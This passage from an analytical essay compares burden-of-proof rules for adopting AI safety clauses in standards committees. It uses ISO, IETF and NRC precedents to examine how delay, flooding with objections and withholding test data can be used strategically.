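ISO's published totals are not enough to answer this. ISO (2024) reported 25,111 published documents at the end of 2023, but it counted standards and specifications together and gave no rates of confirmation, conversion or withdrawal. ISO's open data list each document's type and could be a starting point for calculating these rates.

The IETF's figures are only slightly better. The RFC Editor's *RFC Status Changes* lists 36 Experimental documents that moved to Historic and only 3 that became Proposed Standards. The list omits experiments that are still open and those that succeeded and reappeared as new documents, so the success rate isn't 3 in 39. Carsten (2012) gives two examples of experiments that reappeared this way, becoming Proposed Standards four and five years later with fixes learned from wider use.

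In October 2021, Nottingham (2021) wrote that "Experiments should end" and proposed retiring several old ones about the web protocol HTTP, including one from 1997. That December, the IETF moved the 1997 experiment and five other HTTP experiments to Historic status. Nobody had been hiding evidence or fighting to keep them, so a review can fail to happen simply because nobody is responsible for doing it.

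### Delay

Delay helps whoever prefers the default, which is the developer until the committee adopts the invented clause. With the original costs, a year's delay saves $100 million in testing. If the danger is real, it also allows $5 billion of damage that the tests would have prevented, most of which would fall on other people. A developer can therefore gain from a delay that is very bad for everyone else, even if it believes the danger is quite likely real.

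A proof-of-safety rule reverses the incentive. A competitor, or a group that wants no release, can keep a model off the market by prolonging the argument about its safety. Under a provisional clause, the developer can try to delay its adoption and then delay the review until the clause expires.

In *RFC 6686*, Bortzmeyer (2012) argues that Microsoft intensely obstructed SPF in the email dispute to promote its own proposal, Sender ID, and that the IETF gave in. This is one engineer's opinion, but a company that can't win the argument does have an incentive to support an experiment on both options, because that keeps its own proposal under consideration.

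The ISO/IEC rules limit some kinds of delay. If a draft passes its main vote but needs technical changes, the committee can hold only one more such vote on the revised text. But any two P-members who disagree with the chair's decision after the vote can force a discussion at a meeting. If no meeting is already planned, calling one requires at least 8 weeks' notice if it is online and 16 if it is in person.

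### Flooding

The split burden is the easiest rule to abuse by flooding a committee with objections, because it requires someone to answer every credible concern. A developer could submit 300 technical comments about the tests, or a safety group could describe 300 ways to misuse a model. If each took half an hour to answer, one person would need nearly four weeks of full-time work. AI models now make such comments very easy to write, but a committee still has to decide which are right.

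Proof of safety has a similar weakness, because an opponent can always name another danger that the developer hasn't ruled out. Flooding is less useful under proof of harm, where the developer wins if the supporters' evidence is weak.

A committee can reduce the work by answering identical objections once. It can also require a fact or an expert's opinion for each concern, as the NRC does for contentions. ISO and IEC wait until the next review to consider comments that arrive after the main vote has closed and comments on the final vote. This keeps a rush of last-minute comments from delaying the standard, but a real fault found late also has to wait, possibly for years.

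### Withholding data

Of the four rules, proof of harm gives developers the strongest incentive to withhold data. If a developer's records show that users have repeatedly got past its safeguards, publishing those records would give the clause's supporters the evidence they need. Chemical companies had a similar incentive under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

Under a split burden, withholding data helps a developer only until someone raises a credible concern. After that, the developer loses if it stays silent. The threshold for a credible concern must therefore be low enough for outsiders to meet with public evidence. Otherwise, the developer can keep the burden from ever shifting by withholding data.

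A rule requiring proof of safety makes a developer produce data, but the developer can still choose which data to submit. It might hire five laboratories and submit only the report from the one that found no problems. Requiring developers to register each test before it begins would make the other four reports harder to hide.

The provisional clause is the most fragile, because it expires if evidence is missing, and developers hold much of that evidence. At a probability of 1 in 20, it is cheaper than the split burden only if the chance of mistakenly letting it expire is below about 29%. If developers could always make it expire, its expected cost would rise from $1.9 billion to $2.8 billion, and the split burden would be clearly better.

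The committee could remove this incentive by keeping the clause in force for any developer that has not supplied its data. Developers with good results would then want to publish them, and those with bad results would gain nothing by withholding them.

The laboratories have the opposite incentive. They earn money as long as the clause lasts, and they supply much of the evidence for keeping it. Someone else should therefore plant the weaknesses and count how many the laboratories find.
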